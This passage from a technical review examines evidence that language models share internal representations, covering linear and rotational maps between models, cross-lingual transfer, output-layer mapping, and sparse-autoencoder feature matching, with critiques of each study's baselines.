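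The accuracy of the fit is a poor substitute for this test. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) fitted ridge maps for 20 pairings of models and explained about half of the variance in the target's states. After shuffling, the figure was −0.22, which is worse than guessing the mean. But *Dead Weights, Live Signals* (2026) cites what appears to be the same work as finding almost no correlation (about −0.07) between variance explained and how often the mapped states corrected the other model's behaviour. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compared 36 pairs of single-language models. An unrestricted linear map had a lower squared error than a rotation (0.44 against 0.69) but matched fewer sentences to their translations (81 per cent against 89).

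Transfer accuracy measures only the parts of a state that the task needs. For example, country names could transfer perfectly between two models that represent tone or grammar differently.

### Beyond factual recall

Factual recall is a favourable case because the subject's identity is concentrated at one token and the answer is short. A model solving a mathematics problem may spread intermediate results over many tokens and layers, so replacing one vector would not transfer its reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also used only facts that both models recall, and they used the same 16 relations for fitting and testing. Their split by subject therefore measures generalisation to new countries or books, not to new kinds of question.

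*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* separates the data behind its rotations from the test data more strictly. The rotations came from about 4,000 translated sentences, mostly unrelated to the test, and were used to move representations of countries from an English model into models of five other languages. The answer that fits the English model's country became more probable in 66 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 76 to 98 per cent using the recipient's own states and about 50 per cent using random vectors. A rise in probability is a looser criterion than generating the answer. The number of test cases per language, 870, matches the number of ordered pairs among just 30 countries, and the researchers chose the first layer to replace based on results from the same cases.

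The Jacobian-space study went beyond facts by adding a direction to the recipient's states instead of replacing a state. It fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others, across 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". At middle depth, these side effects of the rotated direction correlated at 0.78 with those of the recipient's own direction, compared with 0.85 for the best linear map.

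The same method worked both ways between language models and image classifiers never trained on text, in all 437 pairs. However, the rotated directions had only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the recipient model's own directions. In the classifiers, about two thirds of the effect also reached closely related classes, so much of what transferred was the broad category.

Cárdenas Piepereit found a case in which converted states matched the correct ones fairly often but did not produce a working transfer. A trained network converted states from one language model to another in three pairs of models. In every pair, the converted state was closer to the correct state than to any of 19 others for 45 to 50 per cent of questions. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted converted states into the recipient model while it generated text freely, with 30 trials per pair. The text resembled the intended question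 in seven trials for one pair and in none for the other two, which both had Mistral-7B as the recipient.

Those trials compared correct questions with wrong ones but did not include the recipient's own states, so it is unclear whether this kind of insertion could have worked in Mistral-7B at all. A Mistral-7B model did accept keys from Llama-3.1-8B in *Plato's Key*, although its 34 per cent was the lowest of the 20 results.

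### Reading final states through another model's output layer

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, made the exchange at the end of the network. They fitted linear maps on 4,000 examples to convert one model's final states into another's coordinates, then used the second model's output matrix to choose each next token. The first model does all the processing in this arrangement. The best of the 34 model pairs produced coherent text, which two language-model judges rated 3.9 to 4.7 out of 10. Large models on their own scored about 6.5 to 7.1.

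Pairs with a very small source model failed. Among 23 pairs of larger models, mapping quality rose with the share of tokens that match, position by position, when the two tokenizers split the same text (correlation 0.90). Other factors matter too, since mapping Mistral-Nemo to Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.13 and the reverse scored 1.86, although the share of matching tokens is the same in both directions.

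Successful mapping at the last layer is weaker evidence of shared processing than successful mapping at a middle layer. A model's final state has to encode its next-token predictions, so a linear map can probably connect the final states of any two models that make similar predictions. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70 per cent with its own output matrix and 68 per cent with that of Llama-3-8B. Llama scored only 58 per cent by itself, so the answers evidently came from Qwen.

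Gorbett and Jana conclude that models are compatible only in their last one or two layers. They repeated the test at several depths for one pair of models, in both directions, and accuracy was zero up to three quarters of the way through the network. Their result differs from the middle-depth transfers described above because they sent the converted middle states straight to the output matrix, which normally receives final states. Cheng and colleagues first passed the converted states through the recipient's remaining layers. A model's own middle states might also produce nonsense if they skipped those layers, and scoring them in the same way would show whether the map is at fault.

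### Matching individual features

A rotation relates two models' whole representation spaces. The claim that the models have learned the same features is more specific, and the evidence for it usually comes from sparse autoencoders, which represent each internal state using only a few of many features. Two models' features have no common order, so researchers have to match them before comparing them.

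*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares eight pairs of models. The main text covers four of them: two sizes of Pythia, two generations of Gemma, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. The four-step method requires both models to share a tokenizer, which largely confines it to related models.

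1. Run the same text through both models, and match each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most.
2. Discard matches that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, and keep only those that share a keyword among their five strongest tokens.
3. Remove matches in which several features have the same partner.
4. Compare how the remaining features' directions are arranged in the two models, and test the score against random pairings of features.

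Lan and colleagues found significant similarity, especially in middle layers. The score covers only the features that passed the filters, so it can be high even if many features have no counterpart. Random pairing is an easy baseline to beat because it skips the selection in the first three steps. A stricter baseline would shuffle the text for one model and then repeat the whole procedure, including the filters.

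In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) applied the method to one pair of models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that first discards weak directions. SVCCA scores peaked at 0.73, compared with 0.005 to 0.034 for random pairings, but RSA scores on the same matched features peaked at only 0.22. Unlike RSA, SVCCA largely ignores stretching, so the two models' features may occupy corresponding subspaces while the distances between them differ considerably.

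Agreement also varied by subject. Features for emotions and time together scored 0.62, whereas features for countries and people scored 0.03, below the 0.13 for random pairings. Son and colleagues describe universality as a property of the Gemma family, but one pair of models can't support a conclusion about a family. They also suggest that researchers could develop interpretability tools on the small model and use them unchanged on the large one, but an RSA of 0.22 gives little support for this.

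### A seemingly random rotation between seeds

Even models that differ only in their random seed need a conversion. In the post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann examines the rotations that connect one copy of Pythia-70m with eight others, at seven points in the network. If R were a random draw from all rotations of d coordinates, its distance from the identity matrix (no rotation) would be about

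$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F\approx\sqrt{2d}$$

For 512 coordinates this is 32.0, and the measured average was 31.99. The eigenvalues, which describe a rotation's angles, were also spread as they would be for a random rotation.

These two tests can't prove randomness. A matrix that shifts every coordinate one place along and moves the last to the front is completely regular, yet it has a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann ruled out simple reorderings of this kind by searching for the closest one, which was hardly closer to R than the identity was. Some of the randomness could also come from the fit, because directions with little variance barely constrain the rotation. Fitting R on two separate halves of the data would show how much of R is stable.

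McCann also reports that the features of two copies' autoencoders point in nearly the same directions before any rotation, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. This is hard to reconcile with randomly rotated spaces, where the best match for a feature among tens of thousands would have a cosine of only about 0.2. The high cosines may arise because the autoencoders began training from the same random weights and kept many of their initial directions. But the autoencoders still needed a rotation to work on other copies, so a high cosine between features is not evidence that a tool will transfer.

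The frame can also change during training. In one copy, an autoencoder fitted to the final model failed on the same layer early in training, and a rotation raised the variance explained from −0.86 to 0.73. McCann considers this the least certain result because it comes from one layer of one copy. If it holds more widely, a map between two models may need refitting whenever a developer trains either one further.
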